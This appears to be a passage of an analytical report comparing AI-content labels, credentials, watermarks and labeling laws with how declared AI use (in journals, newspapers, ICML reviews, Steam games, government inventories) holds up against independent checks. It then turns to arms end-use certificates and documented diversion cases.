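| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the tools differ and a single file changes a September figure by six points or more. But Instagram's rise is too large to be explained by the small sample.

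IPTC explained many of the failures in March. Meta's generator marked its images with an ordinary metadata tag, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA manifests. LinkedIn read manifests but not the tag, so it labeled all the images from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifest. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67% because each missed the images from one of the three companies. Instagram apparently read only the tag.

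Some of these gaps remained in September. Only Google's Gemini had both an image and a video that every platform labeled. TikTok and YouTube did not label OpenAI's files, although other tools could read the manifests and watermarks in them. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, so most of the failures happened at the platforms.

Test uploads arrive with their signals intact, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts to see what happens to ordinary ones. They searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for terms about AI. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand and found 75 deepfakes. Following EU guidelines, they defined a deepfake as a realistic fabricated or altered scene that a viewer could take for real. Of the 43 deepfakes found through searches on sensitive subjects, only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label.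 The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post only when they saw clear signs of fabrication, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They also often disagreed before settling on a classification.

Uploaders still apply many of the AI labels themselves. Among labels whose source was visible, creators had applied 42% on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose some realistic AI content, though Instagram's rule does not cover still images. X has no such rule. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that when users break disclosure rules, few platforms do more than add the label themselves.

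Advertisers appear to disclose even less. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, of which two disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and its detector may have flagged some files that contain no AI media. But two disclosures would be very few even if half the flags were wrong.

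Platforms can also mislabel genuine work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described a way to appeal such a label. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its new detection system applied, but not those based on more reliable signals.

### A missing credential

At present, a missing credential shows nothing about whether a picture is real. Most cameras and phones in use and many AI tools don't attach credentials, and screenshots and platforms remove them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. C2PA still advises people to treat files without credentials cautiously, and IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be reason enough for doubt.

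Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made. If it strips every credential, the chance that any given picture is AI-made stays at 10%. If it keeps credentials, and 60 of the AI pictures and 45 of the 900 real ones have them, then 40 of the 895 pictures without credentials are AI-made, or about 4%. A missing credential would then make a picture slightly more likely to be real, because AI tools attach credentials more often than cameras do in this example. But the 40 unmarked AI pictures would include any whose makers deliberately avoided credentials, so a viewer who took a missing credential as reassurance would be trusting those pictures too.

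In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft's Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect viewers to grow more skeptical of unmarked files as credentials spread. That would hurt people with ordinary phones, and they give the example of citizens who record human rights abuses. They urge the industry to keep genuine footage from being discredited because it lacks credentials.

### Adding watermarks and fingerprints

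Credentials are easy to lose, so C2PA proposes combining them with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture that a matching decoder can read. It can survive a screenshot, but it holds very little data, often just a reference number. A fingerprint is a number that software calculates from the picture's appearance and stores in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays roughly the same after small edits, so software can use it to find similar pictures.

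In the flooded street example, the generator would embed the manifest, add a watermark containing a reference number, and store copies of the manifest and fingerprint online. When the volunteer's post loses its manifest, a checker could read the watermark, use the number to find the stored manifest, and learn that an AI tool made the picture. If the watermark is also gone, the checker could search the stored fingerprints for a similar one. Google already puts both manifests and its SynthID watermark on Gemini's pictures, and OpenAI has adopted SynthID too.

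Young and colleagues tested how much confidence the three checks deserve in combination. They assumed that the toolmaker had created and signed the file in a secure data center, then worked through 60 sets of results. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file still had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

The second situation is less common than it sounds. A watermark may survive a screenshot or a platform's compression, but the exact hash no longer matches. The checker could still learn that the picture probably came from the generator, but not that it was unchanged. Young and colleagues would keep these weaker results for investigators and show the public only the high-confidence ones, to avoid misleading people. That would make the public answer more reliable but would leave many AI pictures without one.

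Their other limits are just as important:

- **Offline devices.** A camera or laptop is harder to protect than a data center, because its owner can tamper with it. They think captured photographs need signing hardware built into the device to be trustworthy.
- **Misleading labels.** A trivial AI touch-up can earn a genuine photograph a truthful AI credential, and a site that shows only "AI" then makes the whole picture look fake. They recommend showing where the edit is, with a thumbnail of the original.
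- **Fingerprints.** Similar pictures can match by mistake, so a person should review the matches, and storing enough data to do that is expensive.
- **Determined attackers.** They expect the most capable ones, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three techniques.

Watermarks also bring back the need to trust a company. IPTC points out that a published watermark method is easy to reverse, so companies keep strong methods secret and outsiders must use each company's own checker. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of them.

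### Duties in force in December 2026

Several governments now require some of this marking by law. They put the duty on different parties:

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of generative AI | Mark output so that machines can detect it | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Those who use AI to make deepfakes, except privately | Disclose visibly that AI made or altered them | In force |
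| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a detection tool | Due from August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Detect, keep and display origin data | Due from January 2027 |
| China's labeling rules | AI services and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels, and check uploads | In force |
| India's 2026 rule | Large social media platforms | Ask uploaders about AI, check their answers and label | In force |

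The EU duties began on August 2, 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until December 2. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The accompanying code of practice recommends using both signed metadata and watermarks, according to IPTC. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) adds that the code encourages metadata naming the AI system, its provider and the time.

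The charity would have to disclose that the flooded street is AI-made, because the European Commission's guidelines count a scene as a deepfake if it could plausibly exist, even if it doesn't. But a private person who posted the same picture for fun would not have to disclose it, and that exemption could cover a large share of social media users. The EU's Digital Services Act lists deepfake labels among the measures that the largest platforms should consider against serious risks, but does not make them compulsory.

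In California, the hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's version and the date. The dates in the table come from Young and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026, when the state was still amending the act. They object to the act's call for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because novices can erase visible marks and experts can erase the best hidden ones. They also worry that the 2027 platform rule could lead sites to display ordinary, unsigned metadata as if it were reliable, though anyone can edit it. From 2028, camera makers will have to offer origin data on devices they produce for sale in the state.

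China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, give a hidden AI mark in a file more weight than the uploader's own declaration. A platform must label a file as AI-made if it finds such a mark, as possibly AI-made if it finds no mark but the uploader declares AI use, and as suspected AI-made if there is neither but it detects traces of AI. An older set of Chinese rules forbids anyone to remove or hide the labels.

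India relies most on the uploader. Its rule, in force since February 2026, makes large platforms ask users whether a file is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. As with other negative declarations, the check can disprove an answer of "not AI" but can't confirm it. A Gemini watermark is good evidence that the answer is false, but a file without a mark may come from a tool that doesn't add one, or may be a copy that lost its mark. If the platform finds no mark, it can run software that guesses from the picture's appearance, or it can accept the user's word.

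## Declared AI use compared with independent checks

A platform that relies only on uploaders' declarations never learns how often they are false. In several other settings, people have checked declarations against separate evidence. Most of these checks found more AI use than people had declared, but the evidence also contains errors, and some people who didn't declare AI use weren't required to.

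| Who declared | What they declared | What a check found | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California agencies, 2024 | No high-risk systems, in 198 replies | At least one long-standing system, and six a year later | Nobody knows how many remain unreported |
| New York employers, 2023 | 18 of 391 posted the required audit | No measure of how many should have | Silence may be lawful |
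| Journal authors, early 2025 | 0.43% of papers disclosed AI writing help | AI text at a level of about 17% | It cannot separate polishing from writing |
| American newspapers, 2025 | 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed AI | 9.1% of 186,507 articles flagged | Most papers had no public rule to break |
| ICML reviewers, 2026 | All agreed to use no AI | 795 reviews broke the promise | It misses careful rule-breakers |
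| Steam game developers, mid-2026 | About a third of new games | No independent measure | |

### California's zero

A 2023 law requires California's state agencies to report their high-risk automated decision systems every year. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology wrote to 204 agencies and received 198 replies (97%). None of the agencies reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

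CalMatters (2025), a news outlet, pointed to two agencies whose software seemed to qualify. The corrections department used COMPAS to score most prisoners' risk of reoffending. The employment department had used software from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the 2020 holidays it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department would not say whether it still used the software. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said it was up to agencies to interpret the law. "I only know what they report back ...", he said.

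The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and Thomson Reuters fraud software. The legal definition had not changed. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and agencies had used some of the other systems for several years, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The earlier count of zero was therefore too low by at least one system and probably by more.

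The technology department attributed the longer list to closer questioning of agencies, KPBS reported. But the department describes interviewing only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of those agencies then withdrew seven systems, with the department's agreement. The California Science Center, for example, had switched off its system's automated features. These withdrawals look reasonable, but interviewing only the agencies that answered "yes" can remove wrong entries without finding missing ones. The department does not describe questioning any of the about 165 agencies that answered "none" from the start, though they could file a late correction.

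### New York's silent employers

Since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post the results and notify applicants. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that ranks applicants mainly by a résumé-ranking program's score must therefore post an audit, but a company that uses the same program and gives an interview equal weight need not. Applicants cannot see how much weight a company gives the score.

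*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

The researchers could not call the other 95% violators. They called this situation "null compliance" and listed seven possible explanations for a missing document, including that the employer used no such tool, had never heard of the law, or had commissioned an audit and kept it private. They emailed the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said the law did not apply. One company had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Two others supplied audits the searchers had missed, so the count of 18 may be slightly low. Most of the employers came from a list of those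 that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The city's own enforcement was no more reliable. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the audits that 32 companies posted, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

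The city also relied on complaints to find employers that had posted nothing. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

New York City relies on similar declarations for its own AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state Comptroller, in an August 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit, found that the city still depended on agencies to report which tools they used and had no complete inventory. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That record could mean that agencies were using more tools or reporting more of them, and only a search beyond the agencies' own lists could show how many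 were missing.

### Estimating AI text in journals

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading academic journals and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these policies allowed AI use but required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025.

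To estimate actual use, He and Bu compared the adjectives in papers' abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 100 human abstracts and 11 of every 100 AI abstracts. If it appears in 3 of every 100 new abstracts, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would explain the result. He and Bu's method finds the mixture that best fits all the adjectives together.

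By early 2025 the estimated AI share was roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosure rate. The method estimates a share for a whole batch and does not count papers, although He and Bu describe the result as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI. A 17% share could come from a few papers that AI wrote entirely or from many that it lightly polished. If light polishing is common, more than 17% of papers used AI, and the ratio of papers that used AI to papers that disclosed it is higher than 40 to 1.

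Other limits could make the gap look wider than it is. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can resemble AI text. He and Bu report disclosures found in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals ask for a statement just before the references, so they may have missed some. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some of the papers may predate it.

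Some journals did not require disclosure, but that probably does not explain the gap. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of journals had one. If journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers each, authors were no more likely to disclose when their journal had a policy. He and Bu also found no significant difference between the two groups in how fast AI text grew.

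### Flagged newspaper articles

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Unlike He and Bu's method, Pangram classifies each article individually. It labeled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

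The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Given the sample size, the true disclosure rate among flagged articles is probably between 2% and 7%. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed AI, and two banned it, so the missing disclosures usually broke no published rule.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so the detector's accuracy is especially important. They tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five, a false positive rate of 0.10%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 190 of the 186,507 articles, or about 1% of the 17,059 it did flag. The rate could be higher for a local paper's weather reports, which are more formulaic than national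 opinion pieces.

They also compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on 98% of the articles that Pangram classified as human and 78% of those it classified as AI-generated. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the detectors treat mixed text.

### What a flag proves

A detector's error rate means little without knowing roughly how common AI use is. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 articles with a detector that catches 80% of AI text. This table shows the results if AI use is common or rare, and if the detector wrongly flags one human article in 1,000 or one in 50.

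| Articles that used AI | Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | Wrongly flags 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 10,000 | 720 correct flags, 9 false (1% of flags) | 720 correct flags, 182 false (20%) |
| 10 of 10,000 | 8 correct flags, 10 false (56%) | 8 correct flags, 200 false (96%) |

The better detector's flags are reliable when 9% of articles involve AI use, but most are false when 0.1% do. If an editor acted on its flags in a newsroom where almost nobody used AI, most of the reporters accused would be honest.

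Errors matter less for an estimate of a whole group, because a researcher can correct for them. If the detector flags a share *r* of articles, catches a share *s* of AI articles and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI articles is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With Russell and colleagues' flagged share of 9.1%, their false-flag rate of 0.10% and the invented 80% catch rate, the true share would be about 11%. It is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more AI articles than it wrongly flags human ones.

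One of California's six high-risk systems is an AI detector, Turnitin, which California State University uses to help judge whether students wrote their essays with AI. According to the California Department of Technology, the university acknowledges that outside researchers have found false positives, especially for non-native English writers and simple, formulaic essays. The university requires a person to review every flagged essay before any discipline.

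### A promise that the organizers tested

The clearest test of declarations that no AI was used comes from ICML, a major machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. For 2026, the organizers had each reviewer work under one of two rules. One banned AI completely, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organizers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule.

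Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI submitted 795 reviews written with it. Some of these reviewers had to review because they had submitted their own papers to the conference. The organizers rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) linked to 398 such reviewers. They also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

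The organizers looked for direct evidence of AI in the text of reviews, rather than using software that guesses from writing style, and a person then confirmed every case. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review from a reviewer under the ban at one in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest reviews would, on average, accuse ten honest reviewers for every 10,000 who each wrote one review. The conference could impose a severe penalty largely because its check made so few false accusations.

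The check missed many violations, so the 795 it found are a minimum. The organizers admit that a reviewer could easily have evaded it, especially because it was public knowledge for most of the review period. They expected it to catch mainly people who gave the paper to a chatbot and copied out the answer. The 795 violations were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people allowed to use AI, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use it was higher.

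ICLR, another machine-learning conference, applied a similar penalty to authors in 2026. It required them to disclose AI use and planned to reject papers with extensive undisclosed use.

### Declared and undeclared AI in games

Valve requires developers who sell games on Steam, its online store, to declare generative AI use when they submit a game, and the declaration appears on the game's store page. The first games under this rule appeared in February 2024, and the share declaring AI rose from about 1% to 7% in a month, according to fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*. Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) reports that the share reached about 20% of new releases in 2025. It reached about a third by mid-2026.

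No one appears to have published a check of these declarations against the games. Video Games Chronicle thought the true number was probably higher. The rising share could reflect more AI use, more honesty or both. *Steam Next Fest sees one in five demos labeled for generative AI* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a June 2026 count that found declarations on 1,704 of the 8,700 games in Steam's Next Fest showcase, or 19.5%. That count covers a single event, so it does not show that declarations fell.

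Valve has also changed what developers must declare. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* reports that the revised form concentrates on content "consumed by players", such as art, music and writing, and that behind-the-scenes development tools are "not the focus". A studio that wrote all its code with AI could therefore have little to declare. The disclosure is enough for customers who want to avoid AI art, but not for those who object to any use of AI.

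The Indie Game Awards asked a broader question and received a false answer. The Express Tribune's *Indie Game Awards withdraw Clair Obscur honours over generative AI asset use* reports that a representative of the French studio Sandfall Interactive agreed at submission that the studio had used no generative AI in developing *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game on December 18, 2025. The studio confirmed the same day that it had used AI art in production, and the organizers withdrew both prizes two days later.

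The evidence had been public for months. The A.V. Club reported that screenshots from around the game's April launch showed a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated pictures and text, which the studio soon replaced. According to Bang Premier's *Clair Obscur*, Sandfall explained that a small number of placeholder textures had briefly appeared in the game. Replacing the posters did not make the statement "no generative AI was used in development" true. The organizers could have found the screenshots before the ceremony with an ordinary web search.

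### Ignorance, narrow reading and concealment

A check can show that a declaration was false without showing why. Some people do not know that they used AI or that they had to report it, some interpret the rule as not applying to them, and some deliberately hide their AI use. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

Much of the failure to disclose AI use in publishing is probably due to ignorance. He and Bu think that many authors know little about the new policies or are unsure how much AI use they must report. Nearly 800 more of the journals they studied began requiring disclosure between January and October 2025, so the rule was new to many authors. Reporters can also publish AI text unknowingly. Russell and colleagues found an article that seemed to be a reporter's own work but included a quotation that AI had probably written. They recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors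 to declare AI use when they submit a piece, which would at least make the rule hard to miss.

The most likely explanation for California's zero is a narrow reading of the law's definition. The corrections department knew that it used COMPAS, and a year later it classified the program differently under the same definition. It may have left COMPAS out at first because staff can override the program's recommendations, but the law also covers systems that merely "assist" a decision. Some New York employers made a similar mistake when they told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. *Null Compliance* points out that this is not enough to exempt them from the law.

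Employers can also benefit from reading the law narrowly. The 23 employers that told the researchers the law did not apply to them may all have been right, but a wrong answer would have saved them the cost of an audit and the risk of publishing a bad result. Nobody outside the companies could check how much weight their managers gave the software.

The best evidence of deliberate concealment in New York comes from auditors. Several told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Employers have a legal reason to withhold these audits. Each one includes an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing a low ratio could help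 someone sue the employer. The city's fine of up to $1,500 a day adds up to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, because the companies that posted audits may have had better tools.

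Writers also have a reason not to disclose AI use. Pew Research surveys cited by Russell and colleagues found that 56% of Americans would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it. He and Bu suggest that academic authors fear harsher reviews and damage to their reputations. They cite Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), on how disclosing AI use erodes trust, and a paper by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) on the social penalty for using AI. Authors who disclose may therefore be penalized, while colleagues who rely on AI just as much but don't disclose it are not. This motive is plausible, but that doesn't show how many of the authors who didn't disclose were acting on it.

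ICML's reviewers had explicitly agreed to a rule that banned all AI use, so few could have been unaware of it or misread it. Agarwal and colleagues still declined to judge anyone's intentions. Some reviewers may have forgotten the promise or broken it under deadline pressure. Others may have agreed only to keep AI out of reviews of their own papers, since authors who wanted this had to accept the ban themselves, according to ICML.

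To separate these explanations, a regulator could collect answers, explain the rule with examples, and ask again. Changed answers would give a rough measure of ignorance and narrow reading. The regulator could then inspect a random sample of those that still answered "none", where a false answer would be harder to excuse. California has asked twice, and the number of systems reported rose from zero to six. It has not described any inspection of the agencies that still report none.

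## End-use certificates in the arms and chip trade

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use exported goods and for what. The buyer, often a foreign government, is the declarant, and the relying party is the office that issues export licenses in the seller's country. Governments that export weapons have collected such statements for decades, and a few also send officials abroad to look for the weapons afterward.

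### What the buyer signs

*End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010) compares the standards of the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. All three call for the certificate to identify the exporter, the end user, the destination country, the type of goods, their quantity or value, their intended use, the date, and the signer's name and position. Where appropriate, the certificate should also include the buyer's promise not to use the goods for anything else. All three treat a promise not to re-export the goods as optional, and only Wassenaar lists the buyer's consent to on-site inspection.

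A certificate therefore combines facts with promises. A licensing officer can check whether a ministry exists and has ordered 500 rifles, but nobody can check a promise not to pass them on until the ministry has kept or broken it.

A senior official usually signs the end-use certificate for a government buyer. According to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a private buyer signs its own statement, which its government is supposed to certify but does not always. The seller then attaches the document to its license application. Licensing officers use it to judge the risk that the goods will be diverted to someone the license does not cover, and they can compare it with sanctions lists and records of earlier deals.

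Traffickers concentrate on the licensing stage because a license usually makes it fairly easy to get weapons past customs, according to *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study by the research organization Small Arms Survey. Sweden makes fraud harder by printing its own certificates on banknote paper and having the signed copy returned to the licensing office through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country.

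### Checks before and after shipment

Licensing officers can authenticate a certificate by asking the government named on it whether it issued the document. They can also check the contents, for example by asking whether the buyer's army uses that kind of rifle. Some exporting states require delivery verification, in which the importing country's customs service confirms that the goods arrived. Fewer inspect the goods later.

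| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Forged signatures, stamps and letterheads | A real certificate from a corrupt official who vouches for it |
| Verification of the contents | A buyer that does not exist or has no use for the goods | A buyer that later changes its plans |
| Delivery verification | Goods diverted on the way | Goods diverted after they arrive |
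| Inspection after shipment | Goods missing from the buyer's stores | Goods moved after the visit |

Whether authentication exposes a false certificate depends on what the trafficker has paid for. Small Arms Survey describes blank certificates that corrupt officials sold for $200 in Rwanda and $2,000 in Chad. The sellers would not vouch for these if a foreign licensing office called, so one call could expose the fraud. For a much higher fee, sometimes a share of the deal, an official would also vouch for the certificate, and a call to that official would make the exporter more confident in a false document.

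Some licensing officers miss even crude forgeries. One in Poland approved an arms sale on a certificate from the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, which had ceased to exist two years earlier, and the weapons went to Croatia.

Other forgeries are more careful. In 2006 a UN expert group investigating Ivory Coast obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets, apparently signed by Burkina Faso's security minister. Burkina Faso confirmed that the certificate was false, but it had the same date and reference number as a genuine one, so an officer who checked only the number against a register would have found a match.

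Many certificates omit details an officer would need. In 2019 Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 certificates and similar documents linked to diverted arms. Only 35 clearly named the exporter, 14 gave its full address, and nearly half had no unique reference number. If a certificate doesn't name the exporter, sellers in several countries can use it.

Those figures cannot show how much incomplete paperwork raises the risk of diversion, because the investigators had no comparison group of certificates for arms that stayed with their buyers. The sample does show that a signed promise not to re-export arms can fail. Almost all 75 documents contained one, in 19 different wordings, and the weapons were diverted anyway.

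### Three shipments to Liberia

The UN Security Council banned arms sales to Liberia in 1992, and its investigators later reconstructed how suppliers evaded the ban. In three of the cases, suppliers got past different checks.

In July 2000 Ukraine approved the export of five million cartridges to Ivory Coast on a certificate signed by the country's head of state, General Robert Guéï. Ukraine said it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate, and it sent a representative with the cargo, according to Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001). The signature was genuine, but Guéï was part of a scheme to divert the ammunition. Soon after taking custody, the Ivorian military loaded most of it onto another plane, which carried it to Liberia in eight flights.

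In the second case, guns were diverted after they had reached a legitimate buyer. According to Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception*, Uganda's army imported Slovak submachine guns in 2000, found that they did not match the contract, and told its Egyptian broker to return them to the manufacturer. The broker instead sold them to Pecos, a company in Guinea. Human Rights Watch calls Pecos a front company that supplied forged Guinean end-use certificates to the network of the arms dealer Viktor Bout.

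The smugglers used an airliner that a Moldovan company had chartered, supposedly to collect passengers from the United Arab Emirates. The crew arrived to learn that the passengers had already flown home, and accepted a new contract to carry "technical equipment" to Uganda and then Liberia. In Uganda, workers loaded sealed boxes containing 1,000 guns, which officials there believed were going back to Slovakia. The plane landed in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, on November 22.

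Three days later the crew returned for the other 1,250 guns and was stopped only because the Ugandan government had by then learned of the broker's sale to Pecos. Officials looked further, found that the declared destination was Guinea while the flight plan pointed to Liberia, and impounded the plane. Small Arms Survey argues that even regular Slovak inspections of Uganda's stores would not have prevented the diversion, because Uganda believed it was returning the guns.

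In the third case, Yugoslavia approved about 200 tons of old weapons for Nigeria's defense ministry in 2002, but six flights took them to Liberia. The brokers had prepared forged Nigerian end-use certificates for Yugoslav officials. Their requests for the same aircraft to fly to Liberia described the cargo as "mining drilling equipment" for a diamond mine, according to UN News (2002). Nigeria later told UN investigators that the certificates, airport stamps and cargo manifests were forgeries. Yugoslav officials could probably have learned this before the first flight by asking Nigeria.

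UN investigators recommended a standard certificate after both the 2001 and 2002 inquiries. According to the United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001), the first group wanted it to include the signing authority's telephone number and the broker's license. A standard form would make omissions easier to spot and the signing authority easier to call. When the Security Council discussed the idea again in 2008, the United States objected that brokers could forge a standard form too, and argued for inspections before and after shipment. Both sides have reasonable arguments, but neither a better form nor a phone call would have stopped the Ivorian shipment.

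### Moving the goods after signing

A buyer can also break its promise after a genuine certificate has passed every check. On December 12, 2015, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States under a certificate stating that the United States would be the end user. Sixty-eight days later, investigators found its launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the United States and Saudi Arabia had passed such weapons on, apparently to Syrian opposition forces, without the original exporters' permission. Islamic State fighters then seized or otherwise obtained some of them.

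Sometimes the promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether the buyer broke it. In 2003 Switzerland sold more than 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern government that had signed a declaration against re-export. The next year that government donated some of them to another Middle Eastern country, which lost them. The declaration did not define "re-export" or mention gifts. Switzerland rewrote its declaration in 2012 to cover gifts. It also began requiring buyers in riskier countries to admit inspectors, who compare the serial numbers on the weapons with the delivery list.

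A 2008 Small Arms Survey study found that the ten largest exporters of small arms underused delivery verification and largely neglected monitoring after delivery. Domit and colleagues report that more exporters have since added post-delivery checks to their agreements. These checks still require the buyer's cooperation, and many exporters have no embassy in the buyer's country or do not want to offend a customer.

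### What Blue Lantern finds

For years, the United States has published results from its own checks. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern program, officials check foreign parties to commercial arms exports before licensing, before shipment or after delivery. They rate each case favorable or unfavorable.

| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
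| 2024 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 350 | about 95 | 27% |

An unfavorable Blue Lantern check does not necessarily mean that weapons went missing. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*, the 67 unfavorable cases in 2022 resulted from inconsistent applications, conflicting information from foreign companies, or a lack of response. Officials documented no diversions that year, but they found three unauthorized re-exports or transfers and referred seven cases to the department's compliance office.

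Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a trade law firm's summary, gives the causes for 2024, and the firm later published those for 2025:

| Leading cause of an unfavorable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| Unlicensed party | 22 | not listed |
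| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Order or delivery could not be confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| Unauthorized re-export or transfer | 4 | not listed |
| Foreign party's existence could not be confirmed | 1 | 9 |

The 2025 causes add up to 118, more than the number of unfavorable cases, so some cases had more than one cause. A company that refuses to cooperate may be hiding a diversion, or it may resent a visit from American officials. The licensing office can act without knowing the reason, by refusing the license, removing the company from it, or adding the company to a watch list. Silence therefore counts against the declarant in a Blue Lantern case, whereas on California's procurement notice it means that a bidder has nothing to report.

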